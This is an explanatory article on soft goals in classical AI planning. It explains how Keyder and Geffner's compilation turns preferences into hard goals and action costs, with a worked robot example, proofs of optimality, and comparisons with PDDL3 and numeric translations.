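# Soft goals in automated planning: whether preferences can be turned into hard goals without loss

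## Planning with goals, costs and preferences

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can find a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to one that satisfies a goal. In the oldest version of the task, every condition in the goal is compulsory, so a sequence that achieves nine conditions out of ten does not count as a plan. Researchers call these compulsory conditions hard goals. A soft goal is an optional condition with a numerical value, which a plan gains if the condition holds when the plan ends.

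Emil Keyder and Hector Geffner's *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009) gives a short proof that soft goals can be mechanically rewritten as hard goals and costs, so that an ordinary planner finds the same best plans. Most researchers had assumed that planners needed extra machinery to weigh soft goals against each other.

### States, actions and plans

*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. Shakey's builders at the Stanford Research Institute wrote the STRIPS planner (1971) for it, and researchers still use a simplified form of the STRIPS notation.

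A STRIPS problem has four parts, $P = \langle F, I, O, G \rangle$. $F$ is a set of fluents, facts about the world that are true or false in each state and that actions can change. A state is simply the set of fluents that are true in it. $I$ is the initial state, $G$ is the set of fluents that must be true at the end, and $O$ is the set of available actions. Each action $a$ comes with three lists of fluents: its preconditions $Pre(a)$, which must be true before the agent can act, its additions $Add(a)$, which the action makes true, and its deletions $Del(a)$, which it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, the action leads to the state

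$$s' = (s \cup Add(a)) \setminus Del(a).$$

Fluents that are not in the lists stay unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains every fluent in $G$.

Suppose a robot must carry a cup from the hall to the study. A vase stands in the middle of the hall, and the study door is shut. Driving straight across might have the preconditions "robot in hall" and "door open". It adds "robot in study" and deletes "robot in hall" and "vase intact". In this notation, breaking the vase is the same kind of effect as leaving the hall.

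This model assumes that the initial state is fully known, that every action has a single certain outcome, and that only the actions in the plan change anything. Even with these assumptions, problems get large. In Aiello and Georgievski's example of loading containers onto trucks, the loading action has 45 million instances with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Fluents let a modeller describe such a problem without listing every state.

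The original measure of a plan was its length. Action costs refine this by giving each action a non-negative number $c(a)$, which might stand for time, fuel or money, and the cost of a plan is the sum over its actions:

$$c(\pi) = \sum_{i} c(a_i).$$

A plan's total cost includes an action's cost each time the action occurs. Because action costs cannot be negative, a planner that handles only costs cannot represent a reward directly.

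### Soft goals and net benefit

Keyder and Geffner add soft goals to this model with a function $u$ that assigns a positive number to some of the fluents. The fluents with a number are the soft goals. A plan's net benefit, which Keyder and Geffner call its utility, is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost:

$$u(\pi) = \sum_{p\,:\,\pi \models p} u(p) - c(\pi),$$

where $\pi \models p$ means that $p$ is true in the state where the plan ends. A plan is optimal if it satisfies all the hard goals and no other such plan has a higher net benefit.

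In the robot's problem, let delivery of the cup be the hard goal. An intact vase is a soft goal worth 10 and a closed door is a soft goal worth 3. Both conditions are true at the start, so the robot can only preserve them, or restore them after a change. Three plans matter:

| Plan | Vase at the end | Door at the end | Value earned | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | broken | open | 0 | 4 | −4 |
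| B | intact | open | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C | intact | closed | 13 | 11 | 2 |

Suppose that every other plan costs more than A and has a lower net benefit than C. A planner that considers only the hard goal and the costs picks A. When the soft goals are also counted, the best plan is C, though it costs nearly three times as much as A. C costs 2 more than B but keeps a door closed, which is worth 3, so its net benefit is only 1 higher. If the closed door were worth only 1, B would be the best plan.

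The robot could also do nothing. The empty plan has zero cost and leaves the vase and door as they were, so its net benefit is 13, much higher than that of any plan in the table. It is ruled out only because it doesn't deliver the cup, and no amount of value can make up for a missed hard goal. If the cup were a soft goal too, the robot would deliver it only if delivery were worth more than 11. Keyder and Geffner note that in a problem with no hard goals the best net benefit is never negative, since the empty plan is always available. With a hard goal, even the best plan may have a negative net benefit, as it would here if A were the only way to deliver the cup.

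The formula also puts values and costs on one scale, so a value of 10 for the vase means that the robot should accept up to 10 units of extra cost to save it, other things equal. Values add up, so the closed door is worth 3 whether or not the vase survives. Only the final state counts, so Plan C gets the full 3 for the door even though it opens the door before shutting it again.

Soft goals were first used to choose among things to achieve. They can also help keep things as they were, and *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) builds on Keyder and Geffner's method for that purpose.

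### More goals than resources

In *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004), David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center described planning problems with more goals than can be achieved. Space telescopes such as Hubble receive many more requests for observations than they can carry out, and geologists would like a Mars rover to visit far more rocks than its time and energy allow. Smith wrote that planners at the time took one fixed list of goals and failed unless they could achieve all of them. They could not compare the goals' values or pick a subset.

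Mission staff had mostly used a greedy method, going through requests in order of importance and scheduling each one that still fit. This works reasonably well for a satellite that turns quickly or need not turn, because the resources one observation needs hardly depend on the others. It works poorly for a rover, because the choice of goals and the plan depend on each other. In Smith's small example, a rover has eight units of energy and can reach several rocks. Driving to the first rock uses 4 units, taking a sample there uses 3 and taking an image uses 1. Counted separately, the sample needs 7 units and the image 5, which suggests that the rover has enough energy for only one of them. In fact it can do both with exactly 8, since it makes the drive only once.

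Smith addressed this by first solving a simplified version as an orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of fuel tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a set of cities. The planner then uses the solution as guidance on which goals to try and in what order.

Smith's rover has a fixed budget and no reason to save any of it. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, instead emphasized that some goals may cost more than they are worth, even when an agent can achieve all of them. They regarded this as a difference of perspective on a single problem. Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, disagreed, and the robot example supports them. If the cost is capped at 10, plan C is no longer allowed, whatever its net benefit. Domshlak and Mirkis reserve the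 name oversubscription planning for the case with a fixed budget, and net-benefit planning for the trade-off between value and cost.

### Preferences in PDDL3

Soft goals became part of the field's common language through the International Planning Competition, where research groups run their planners on the same problems. Competitors receive those problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. For the 2006 competition Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed a new version, PDDL3, which Gerevini and Long (2005) described in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*. In it a modeller can label a condition as a preference and attach a penalty to its violation. The robot's problem would look like this:

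```
(:goal (and (cup-delivered)
            (preference vase (vase-intact))
            (preference door (door-closed))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-cost)
                     (* 10 (is-violated vase))
                     (* 3 (is-violated door))))
```

A preference counts as true in every state when a plan is checked for validity, so violating one never disqualifies the plan. Preferences affect only the metric, the expression that ranks the valid plans. In the metric, `is-violated` contributes 1 for a preference that fails and 0 for one that holds. The metric gives 17 for plan A, 12 for B and 11 for C. Each figure is 13, the total value available, minus the plan's net benefit. Penalizing failures therefore ranks the plans in the same order as rewarding successes.

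The way a preference is written can change the penalty for violating it. If the hall held five vases, a single preference that all of them stay intact would give the robot a penalty of at most 10, however many it broke. Five separate preferences of the same weight would give it a penalty of 10 for each broken vase. Gerevini and Long let the modeller choose either form. They also considered ranking preferences by priority without numbers, but chose numerical weights as the simpler first step.

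PDDL3 can express preferences about the states a plan passes through, as well as its final state. These are called trajectory preferences, and an example is a preference that a fragile block never have anything on top of it. In the 2006 competition, the "simple preferences" problems had preferences only about the goals, while the "qualitative preferences" problems also had trajectory preferences, according to the International Planning Competition's *Benchmark Domains and Problems of IPC-5*. More than half the planners in the deterministic track supported at least some of PDDL3's new features (Gerevini, Bonet and Givan, 2006, *Fifth International Planning Competition*).

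Two years later the International Planning Competition added a track for this trade-off, the *Net Benefit Optimization track*. Its objective was ["total utility - total cost"], the formula above, and its soft goals were conditions on the final state. The track was for optimal planners, which guarantee a best plan. The organisers also intended to run one for satisficing planners, which look for a good plan without that guarantee, but they cancelled it for lack of participants, according to the International Planning Competition's results (2008). Evidently few planners had been built specially for net benefit, which is one practical reason to look for a way to rewrite these problems so that ordinary planners can solve them.

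The idea is still in use. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which deals with ordering configuration updates safely, adds a penalty to a plan's cost when two updates occur in the less desirable order.

### What it takes to compile a feature away

A compilation automatically rewrites one planning problem into another whose solutions a program can translate back. The most obvious way to try this with soft goals is to make them all hard. For the robot this gives the right answer, plan C, but only because both soft goals are worth the cost of achieving them. If the closed door were worth only 1, the robot would still have to shut it, even though that would not be worth the cost. Worse, the new problem may have no solution. In an example from Benton and colleagues, a truck carries three packages, and there are four soft goals, each to deliver a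 package to a different place. The best plan skips the least valuable delivery, but if all four deliveries are hard goals, no plan exists.

Bernhard Nebel's *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2000) defines what a fair compilation may do. Nebel measures a planning language's expressive power by how concisely it can state problems and plans. The rewritten problem may be at most polynomially larger than the original, and the compiler must translate the actions without using the initial state or the goal. Without the second rule, a compiler could solve the problem itself and output a trivial problem with the same answer, which would make all planning languages equally expressive by this standard.

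Nebel also considers how much longer compilation makes the plans. Some actions have conditional effects, which occur only if some other fact holds. For example, running the typesetting program LaTeX gives correct citations only if the bibliography file is there. Nebel proved that no compilation can remove conditional effects if plans may grow only in proportion to their original length, but that one exists if plans may grow polynomially. A claim that a feature "can be compiled away" is therefore incomplete without a limit on how much the plans may grow.

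Nebel's problems have no costs or values, so a plan either works or does not. With soft goals, the best plans for the compiled problem must also translate back into the best plans for the original. Keyder and Geffner use a target language with hard goals and action costs. They ask whether every problem with soft goals has a counterpart of similar size without them, whose lowest-cost plans correspond to the original's plans with the highest net benefit. In the robot example, the compiled problem would have to make C the lowest-cost plan, although A costs 4 and C costs 11 in the original.

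A stricter version also removes the costs. A planner with only hard goals cannot rank plans, so the question must have a yes-or-no answer. Aghighi and Jonsson (2014) use such a question in *Oversubscription Planning*, asking whether there is a plan with a net benefit of at least a given number $K$. For the robot, there is such a plan when $K$ is 2 but not when $K$ is 3, so the compiled problem should be solvable only in the first case.

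In either version, the rewriting may preserve the best plan but produce a larger problem or one with longer plans, and a planner may take more time to solve it. Some preferences may not fit the formula, because they concern the whole course of a plan or because nobody can put a number on them.

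## How soft goals are rewritten as hard goals

Keyder and Geffner's compilation penalizes a plan for each soft goal it fails to achieve, because action costs cannot be negative and so cannot represent rewards. If an intact vase is worth 10, a plan that leaves it broken incurs a cost of 10. At the end of every compiled plan, the planner goes through the soft goals one by one, adding nothing to the plan's cost for a goal that holds and the goal's full value for one that fails. The plan with the lowest total cost therefore has the highest net benefit.

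The PDDL3 metric also penalizes violations, but a planner needs special methods to work out which preferences a plan violates. In the compiled problem, each penalty is the cost of an ordinary action, so any planner that can add up action costs can handle it.

### The 2007 version and its loophole

The idea first appeared in a simpler form in 2007, in Keyder and Geffner's *Set-Additive and TSP Heuristics for Planning with Action Costs and Soft Goals*. For each soft goal $p$, they created a new fluent $p'$, made it a hard goal, and added two actions that achieve $p'$: $collect(p)$, which requires $p$ to be true and has zero cost, and $forgo(p)$, which has no preconditions and a cost equal to the value of $p$. They first assumed that soft goals are persistent, meaning that once a soft goal is true, no action can make it false.

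The robot's soft goals are not persistent. The vase is intact and the door is closed at the start, so the robot could collect both goals before it moves and then drive through the vase. That compiled plan would satisfy both new hard goals at a total cost of 4, and the planner would return plan A, the worst of the three.

Keyder and Geffner pointed out in the same paper that when actions can delete a soft goal $p$, the compiled problem must force $collect(p)$ to come after all such actions. They could leave this requirement out of their own calculations because they wanted the compiled problem mainly for deriving heuristics, which guide a planner's search by estimating the remaining cost. They derived their heuristics from a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false, so every soft goal is persistent.

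### The full construction

The 2009 version closes the loophole by dividing each plan into two modes. A plan begins in normal mode, which allows only the ordinary actions. An $end$ action then switches it permanently to end mode, which allows only the $collect$ and $forgo$ actions, so the robot can no longer collect for the vase and break it afterwards.

The compiler first ensures that every soft goal $p$ has a complement $\overline{p}$, a fluent that is true exactly when $p$ is false. It needs one because a STRIPS precondition can only require a fluent to be true. If $p$ is false at the start, the compiler puts $\overline{p}$ in the initial state. It also puts $\overline{p}$ in the add list of every action that deletes $p$ and in the delete list of every action that adds $p$. In the robot's problem, "door open" already serves as the complement of "door closed", but the compiler has to create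 "vase broken".

Let $SG$ be the set of soft goals. For each $p$ in $SG$ the compiled problem has two new fluents: $p'$, which means that the planner has settled the account for $p$, and $\overline{p'}$, which means that it has not. The compiled problem $P' = \langle F', I', O', G', c' \rangle$ has these fluents, initial state and goals:

$$F' = F \cup \{p', \overline{p'} : p \in SG\} \cup \{\textit{normal-mode}, \textit{end-mode}\}$$

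$$I' = I \cup \{\overline{p'} : p \in SG\} \cup \{\textit{normal-mode}\}$$

$$G' = G \cup \{p' : p \in SG\}$$

Its actions are the following.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each ordinary action $a$ | $Pre(a)$ and *normal-mode* | $Add(a)$ | $Del(a)$ | $c(a)$ |
| $end$ | *normal-mode* | *end-mode* | *normal-mode* | 0 |
| $collect(p)$ | *end-mode*, $p$, $\overline{p'}$ | $p'$ | $\overline{p'}$ | 0 |
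| $forgo(p)$ | *end-mode*, $\overline{p}$, $\overline{p'}$ | $p'$ | $\overline{p'}$ | $u(p)$ |

In PDDL, the new actions for the robot's door would look like this:

```
(:action end
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (normal-mode)
  :effect (and (end-mode) (not (normal-mode))))

(:action collect-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (door-closed) (door-unsettled))
  :effect (and (door-settled) (not (door-unsettled))))

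(:action forgo-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (end-mode) (door-open) (door-unsettled))
  :effect (and (door-settled) (not (door-unsettled))
               (increase (total-cost) 3)))
```

The goal becomes `(and (cup-delivered) (vase-settled) (door-settled))`, and the metric shrinks to `(:metric minimize (total-cost))`. No preference remains anywhere in the problem.

Both $collect(p)$ and $forgo(p)$ delete the fluent $\overline{p'}$, and no action restores it, so a plan can apply only one of the two actions, and only once, for each soft goal. Without this fluent, a plan could repeat the collect action for the same vase any number of times at zero cost, and every plan would have infinitely many equivalent versions.

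The precondition $\overline{p}$ on $forgo(p)$ prevents a planner from incurring the penalty for a soft goal that it has achieved. The 2007 version lacks this precondition, and so does the compilation in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, which otherwise has much the same structure. An optimal planner never uses an action of cost 10 when an action of cost 0 would have the same effect, so the omission does not change the best plan. A satisficing planner might do so, and the cost of its compiled plan would then understate the plan's net benefit.

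The two constructions also differ in when the ordinary part of the plan may end. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, the action that ends this part has all the hard goals as preconditions. Keyder and Geffner's $end$ requires only normal mode, so the robot could apply it before delivering the cup, and no action in end mode could then deliver it. Such a sequence is not a plan, because delivery is still a hard goal in $G'$, but a planner may waste some effort exploring it.

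### The robot's three plans

Each of the robot's plans now continues with $end$ and one accounting action for each soft goal. After plan B, for instance, the robot applies $end$, then the collect action for the intact vase and the forgo action for the closed door, which has a cost of 3.

| Plan | Original cost | Vase | Door | Compiled cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | forgo, 10 | forgo, 3 | 17 | −4 |
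| B | 9 | collect, 0 | forgo, 3 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 11 | collect, 0 | collect, 0 | 11 | 2 |

Plan C had the highest cost of the three plans before compilation and has the lowest after it. Each plan's compiled cost equals its PDDL3 metric value, which is 13 (the total value of the two soft goals) minus the plan's net benefit.

Doing nothing would have a compiled cost of 0, because the robot could collect for both soft goals immediately, but it still isn't a valid plan because the robot wouldn't make the delivery.

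### Why the best plans correspond

The table suggests a general rule, and Keyder and Geffner's 2007 paper sketches the reasoning behind it. Subtracting the same constant from the net benefit of every plan does not change which plan is best, so one can subtract the total value of all the soft goals. The result is the negative of a sum: the plan's cost plus the value of every soft goal it misses. Maximizing this result is the same as minimizing the sum, which is the cost of the compiled plan.

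The 2009 paper turns this into three propositions. They rest on a fact about the form of compiled plans. Suppose the problem has at least one soft goal. A plan for $P'$ must make $p'$ true for each soft goal $p$, and only $collect(p)$ and $forgo(p)$ can do that. Both need end mode, which only $end$ can start. After $end$, normal mode never returns, so every ordinary action comes before it and only accounting actions come after it. Every plan for $P'$ therefore has the form

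$$\pi' = \langle \pi, end, \pi'' \rangle,$$

where $\pi$ consists of ordinary actions and $\pi''$ contains exactly one accounting action for each soft goal. The state in which $\pi$ ends determines which one: $collect(p)$ if $p$ is true there and $forgo(p)$ if it is false. Keyder and Geffner call such a $\pi'$ an extension of $\pi$.

**Proposition 1.** *If $\pi'$ is an extension of $\pi$, then $\pi$ is a plan for $P$ if and only if $\pi'$ is a plan for $P'$.*

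Suppose first that $\pi$ is a plan for $P$. Normal mode holds from the start and no ordinary action ends it, so the robot can carry out all of $\pi$ in the compiled problem and then apply $end$. For each soft goal $p$, either $p$ or $\overline{p}$ is true, so one of the two accounting actions is available and adds $p'$. None of the new actions changes a fluent of the original problem, so the hard goals that $\pi$ achieved stay true. All of $G'$ then holds, so the extended sequence $\pi'$ is a plan for $P'$.

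Now suppose that $\pi'$ is a plan for $P'$. All the original hard goals are true when it finishes. Since neither $end$ nor any accounting action can make an original fluent true, those goals were already true before $end$. The ordinary part $\pi$ therefore achieves them and is a plan for $P$.

**Proposition 2.** *Of two plans for $P$, the one with the higher net benefit has the extensions with the lower cost.*

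Let $U$ be the total value of all the soft goals, $U = \sum_{p \in SG} u(p)$. Only the ordinary actions and the $forgo$ actions cost anything, and an extension of $\pi$ contains $forgo(p)$ exactly when $\pi$ misses $p$. Therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
c'(\pi') &= c(\pi) + \sum_{p \in SG\,:\,\pi \not\models p} u(p) \\
&= c(\pi) + U - \sum_{p \in SG\,:\,\pi \models p} u(p) \\
&= U - u(\pi).
\end{aligned}
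$$

The middle line holds because the value a plan misses is the total value minus the value it earns. Since $U$ is the same for every plan, a higher $u(\pi)$ means a lower $c'(\pi')$.

**Proposition 3.** *A plan $\pi$ is optimal for $P$ if and only if its extension $\pi'$ is optimal for $P'$.*

Every plan for the compiled problem $P'$ extends some plan for the original problem $P$, so every low-cost plan for $P'$ has a counterpart in $P$. A program can recover the plan for $P$ by deleting the $end$ action and everything after it.

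The identity $c'(\pi') = U - u(\pi)$ is stronger than Proposition 3 requires. It preserves the ranking of plans, including ties, and the exact difference in value between any two plans. Plan B is 1 worse than plan C on either measure. This matters for satisficing planners, which often find a poor plan first and then improve it. A planner that lowers the compiled cost from 17 to 12 has raised the net benefit by exactly 5, even if it never finds the best plan.

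However, the compilation does not preserve ratios between plans. Some planners guarantee a plan whose cost is within a certain percentage of the minimum. A planner with a 10 percent guarantee may return plan B, since 12 is within 10 percent of 11, yet B has only half the net benefit of C. Adding a soft goal that no plan can achieve makes this worse. If the goal is worth 1,000, every plan's compiled cost rises by that amount, giving 1,017, 1,012 and 1,011. The differences are unchanged, but all three plans are now within 1 percent of the minimum, including the one that breaks the vase.

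### What the new hard goals require

A plan meets the compiled hard goal for the vase either by ending with the vase intact or by incurring a penalty of 10. A plan can therefore satisfy every hard goal in the compiled problem without achieving any soft goal, as plan A does.

The compiled problem therefore still has a plan even though Benton and colleagues' truck cannot make all four of its deliveries. The truck makes three and incurs a penalty for skipping the least valuable one. By Proposition 1, the compiled problem has a solution whenever the original does.

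Keyder and Geffner observe that soft goals seem to pose two linked problems: which of them to pursue, and how to achieve those at low cost. With $m$ soft goals there are $2^m$ possible selections. The planner searches the compiled problem for a low-cost plan without listing these selections or choosing one in advance. The state the plan reaches determines which soft goals it can mark as satisfied at zero cost.

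The compilation encodes the preferences as the costs of the $forgo$ actions. If the closed door is worth 1 instead of 3, the compiler sets the cost of $forgo(\textit{door-closed})$ to 1 and changes nothing else. Plan B then costs 10 and plan C still costs 11, so B becomes the best plan even though the hard goals have not changed.

A planner that ignores costs therefore ignores the preferences. It treats $collect$ and $forgo$ as equally good, since each achieves the same hard goal in one step. Keyder and Geffner saw this in their 2007 experiments, in which a rover could earn rewards by sending back data about rocks. The planner FF, whose heuristic ignores action costs, gave up all the rewards. So did a variant of FF that added up the costs of the actions behind its estimates but still chose those actions without regard to cost.

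The compiler also cannot determine what a vase is worth. It copies the modeller's numbers, so if the modeller assigns an irreplaceable vase a value of 2, an optimal planner will find the best plan for that value. The theorem covers preferences that have already been expressed as numbers on the same scale as the action costs.

### Size, length and the order of the accounts

For $m$ soft goals, the construction adds $2m + 2$ fluents, plus at most $m$ complements that the original problem lacked. It also adds $2m + 1$ actions, $m$ hard goals, and one precondition to each ordinary action. The robot's problem has two soft goals, so it gains six fluents and a complement for the vase, along with five actions and two hard goals. The number of new actions grows linearly with the number of soft goals, so 100 soft goals would add 201 actions.

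Every compiled plan has $m + 1$ more steps than the original, one for each soft goal and one for $end$, so the robot's plans gain three steps. This number does not depend on the length of the original plan, so the construction stays well within the polynomial growth that Nebel allowed for conditional effects. Nebel also required a compiler to translate actions without using the goal. This compiler uses the list of soft goals and their values to write the new actions, which breaks the rule if that list counts as part of the goal. Even then, the breach is harmless because the compiler does no planning of its own.

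The additions can still be large when there are many soft goals. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* treats every fluent as something to keep unchanged if possible, so it adds $2|F| + 2$ actions, where $|F|$ is the number of fluents. A twenty-step plan in a problem with a thousand fluents would end with a thousand accounting steps.

Those steps make search harder because a planner can handle the soft goals in any order. With $m$ soft goals there are $m!$ orders, all with the same actions, cost and result. Ten soft goals give 3,628,800 orders for each original plan. A planner that recognizes states it has already reached avoids most of this repeated work, but each set of handled soft goals is still a different state. Ten soft goals allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such sets for every state in which the original plan might end.

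Keyder and Geffner remove these duplicates by fixing an arbitrary order $p_1, \ldots, p_m$. They add $p'_i$ to the preconditions of both $collect(p_{i+1})$ and $forgo(p_{i+1})$, so the planner can handle each soft goal only after the one before it. If the vase comes first, the robot must collect or forgo the vase goal before the door goal. Each original plan then has exactly one extension, and ten soft goals produce a chain of 11 states in end mode instead of 1,024. The order doesn't affect the plan's cost, because the ordinary actions are finished and whether each goal is collected or forgone depends only on the state they produced.

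### An earlier translation with numeric variables

Other researchers had already translated preferences out of PDDL3, but into a different form. In 2006, Stefan Edelkamp published a method that turns each preference into a numeric variable, and *Large-Scale Optimal PDDL3 Planning with MIPS-XXL*, by Edelkamp, Jabbar and Nazih, describes how it works in their planner. In a paper for the *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning* at the 2006 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the same three researchers asked whether PDDL3's new features had really enriched the language, and answered by translating them into PDDL2, an earlier version that already had numeric variables.

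For the robot's vase, the translation creates a variable that records whether the plan currently violates the preference. An action that deletes "vase intact" increases the variable, and an action that adds "vase intact" decreases it. If the robot drives across the middle of the hall twice, however, both trips delete "vase intact" and the variable reaches 2, although there was only one vase to break. Edelkamp and colleagues mention setting the variable to 0 or 1 instead, which is how Keyder and Geffner describe the method. The planner then minimizes the plan's cost plus each variable multiplied by its weight.

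This translation also eliminates soft goals, without modes or accounting steps. Its disadvantage is that it turns a problem with only true-or-false facts into a numeric one and makes the quality of a plan depend on the values of variables in its final state as well as on its actions. Keyder and Geffner write that the heuristics of the time could not handle such a metric.

A penalty that can be removed later also makes it harder to abandon unpromising plans. Suppose that plan C consists of plan B followed by shutting the door at a cost of 2. After the steps of plan B, the total is 12, with 9 for the actions and 3 for the open door. Shutting the door adds 2 and removes the penalty of 3, so the total falls to 11. A planner that discarded every partial plan with a total of 12 or more would lose the best plan just before completing it. Edelkamp and colleagues report that, because the cost could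 fall as well as rise, they had to look at all the states to be sure of an optimal plan. Their planner first ran a heuristic search, restarting with a stricter cost limit each time it found a plan. If that search did not finish in the time allowed, the planner switched to a breadth-first search that stored its states on a hard disk.

In Keyder and Geffner's compiled problem, a plan's cost never falls as actions are added. The same plan costs 9 before the robot shuts the door, 11 afterwards, and still 11 after both soft goals have been accounted for. Penalties for missed soft goals are added only once, when the plan can no longer achieve them. So once a planner has found a plan that costs 11, it can drop any partial plan whose cost has already reached 11.

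Because the penalties are postponed, breaking the vase does not increase a partial plan's running cost, even though the penalty of 10 is now unavoidable if the robot cannot repair the vase. The planner depends on its heuristic to anticipate this penalty. Since $forgo(\textit{vase-intact})$ is an ordinary action with an ordinary cost, a heuristic that takes costs into account can include it in its estimate of the remaining cost.

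### Net benefit as a shortest path

Domshlak and Mirkis describe the same idea with a graph. Each state is a node, and each action from one state to another is an edge whose length is the action's cost. Ordinary planning with action costs is a shortest-path problem on this graph. They add an artificial final node $s^*$, draw an edge of length zero to it from every state that satisfies the goal, and look for the shortest path from the initial state to $s^*$.

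For net-benefit planning, the edges to $s^*$ get different lengths. If $u(s)$ is the value of ending in state $s$, Domshlak and Mirkis give the edge from $s$ the length

$$c(s, s^*) = \sum_{s' \neq s} u(s'),$$

the combined value of all the other states in which the plan could have ended. This equals $T - u(s)$, where $T$ is the total value of all the states. A path that follows plan $\pi$ to state $s$ and then takes the final edge has length $c(\pi) + T - u(s)$, or $T$ minus the plan's net benefit. The shortest path again gives the best plan. The formula needs every state to have a finite value, so when there are hard goals one leaves out the states that miss them and draws no edge from those states to $s^*$.

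Suppose the robot's graph has only four states in which the cup is in the study, one for each combination of vase and door. Their values are 0, 3, 10 and 13, which add up to 26. Plan A ends in the state worth 0, so its final edge has length 26. The final edges for plans B and C have lengths 16 and 13. The complete paths have lengths 30, 25 and 24, each 13 more than the compiled cost of the same plan. Domshlak and Mirkis use a larger constant than Keyder and Geffner, but the ranking of the plans and the differences in cost between them are the same.

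The picture has one starting point and one destination, so a planner can use a standard shortest-path search such as A\*, with the heuristics that researchers developed for problems without soft goals. Domshlak and Mirkis note that van den Briel and colleagues had already proved in 2004 that net-benefit planning and ordinary planning are equally hard in the worst case. That result did not provide a practical way to rewrite a compactly described problem.

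The graph alone does not supply such a method either, because a problem with $n$ fluents can have $2^n$ states, and a compiler that wrote a separate final edge for each would produce an enormous problem. Keyder and Geffner avoid this by using the fact that the values of soft goals add up. They split the final edge into one step per soft goal, so the same few actions work for every state. From the state where the vase is broken and the door is open, a single edge of cost 13 becomes a step of cost 10 followed by a step of cost 3. If an intact vase and a closed door were worth more together than separately, two independent costs would not be enough, and the compiler would have to account for the combination as well.

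## Preferences over combined conditions and over whole plans

The robot's soft goals are single fluents, and each adds its value to a plan whether or not the other holds. Suppose the owner still values an intact vase at 10 and a closed door at 3, but values the two together at 18, which is 5 more than the sum. The extra 5 is the value of the formula "vase intact and door closed", and no fluent in the problem represents that formula.

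### Values on formulas

Keyder and Geffner extend their compilation to such cases by giving a formula $A$ its own fluent, $p_A$, which is false during the ordinary part of the plan. After the last ordinary action and before any collect or forgo action, the planner can make $p_A$ true at zero cost if $A$ holds. The compilation then treats $p_A$ like any other soft goal.

If $A$ is a disjunction of conjunctions, $D_1 \vee \ldots \vee D_n$, the compiler adds $n$ zero-cost actions. Action $a_i$ has precondition $D_i$ and adds $p_A$, so any one true conjunction is enough to achieve $p_A$. The owner's bonus is a single conjunction, so it needs only one action. The total value available is now 18, and plans A, B and C have compiled costs of 22, 17 and 11. Plan C's lead over plan B grows from 1 to 6.

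A conjunction of disjunctions, $C_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge C_n$, is harder to compile because a STRIPS precondition cannot contain "or". The compiler creates a fluent $p_i$ for each disjunction $C_i$. For each member of $C_i$, it adds an action that requires that member and makes $p_i$ true. A final action requires all of $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and adds $p_A$. Twenty disjunctions of two fluents each need 41 actions. Expanding the same formula into a disjunction of conjunctions would produce $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, conjunctions, each with its own action.

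The planner need not use these actions. A plan can end with the vase intact and the door closed, omit the action that adds $p_A$, and still incur the penalty of 5. Compiled cost therefore matches net benefit exactly only for the lowest-cost way of completing each plan, which a satisficing planner may not find.

### Penalties

Some conditions have a negative value, so a plan should end without them if avoiding them costs less than the penalty. Keyder and Geffner's example is $u(p \wedge q) = -10$, a penalty of 10 for ending with both $p$ and $q$ true. Suppose $p$ means that the study door is open and $q$ that the study window is open, which together cause a draught. Adding an action that costs 10 and requires $p$ and $q$ would not impose the penalty by itself, because the planner would leave the action out.

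Keyder and Geffner instead replace the penalty with a reward of the same size for the negation. The penalty of 10 for "door open and window open" becomes a reward of 10 for "door closed or window closed", or $\overline{p} \vee \overline{q}$. This is a disjunction of two one-fluent conjunctions, so the compiler adds a fluent $r$ for "no draught" and two zero-cost actions that achieve it, one requiring $\overline{p}$ and the other $\overline{q}$. The fluent $r$ then gets the usual collect and forgo actions.

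| Door | Window | Original penalty | Ways to make $r$ true | Extra cost after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 10 | none | 10 |
| open | closed | 0 | through the window | 0 |
| closed | open | 0 | through the door | 0 |
| closed | closed | 0 | through either | 0 |

The last column equals the original penalty because two constants cancel. Turning the penalty into a reward adds 10 to every plan's net benefit, and the compiled cost is the total available value, also 10, minus that net benefit.

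Negating a disjunction of conjunctions gives a conjunction of disjunctions of the same size, and vice versa, so penalties on formulas in either form are about as easy to compile as rewards. Keyder and Geffner's program handled conjunctions but not soft goals with "or", "for all" or "there exists", so they excluded the competition domains that contained those from their tests.

### How many formulas a preference may need

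With rewards and penalties on formulas, a modeller can express any value function over end states. For each state $t$, let $\varphi_t$ be the conjunction that lists every fluent as true or false exactly as it is in $t$. Only one of these conjunctions holds when a plan ends, so any function $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) = \sum_{t} v(t)\,[s \models \varphi_t],$$

where the bracket is 1 if $\varphi_t$ holds in $s$ and 0 otherwise. With $n$ fluents the sum has $2^n$ terms.

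Almost no value function can be written as a sum with fewer than $2^n$ formulas. A value function is a list of $2^n$ numbers that the modeller may choose freely, so the value functions form a space of $2^n$ dimensions. Fixing $k$ formulas and varying only their values gives a space of at most $k$ dimensions. There are only finitely many such spaces, because only finitely many formulas over $n$ fluents differ in the states where they hold. Finitely many spaces with fewer than $2^n$ dimensions cannot cover a space with $2^n$ dimensions. If the values are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, ten formulas are enough, one for each binary digit, but most such formulas are exponentially long.

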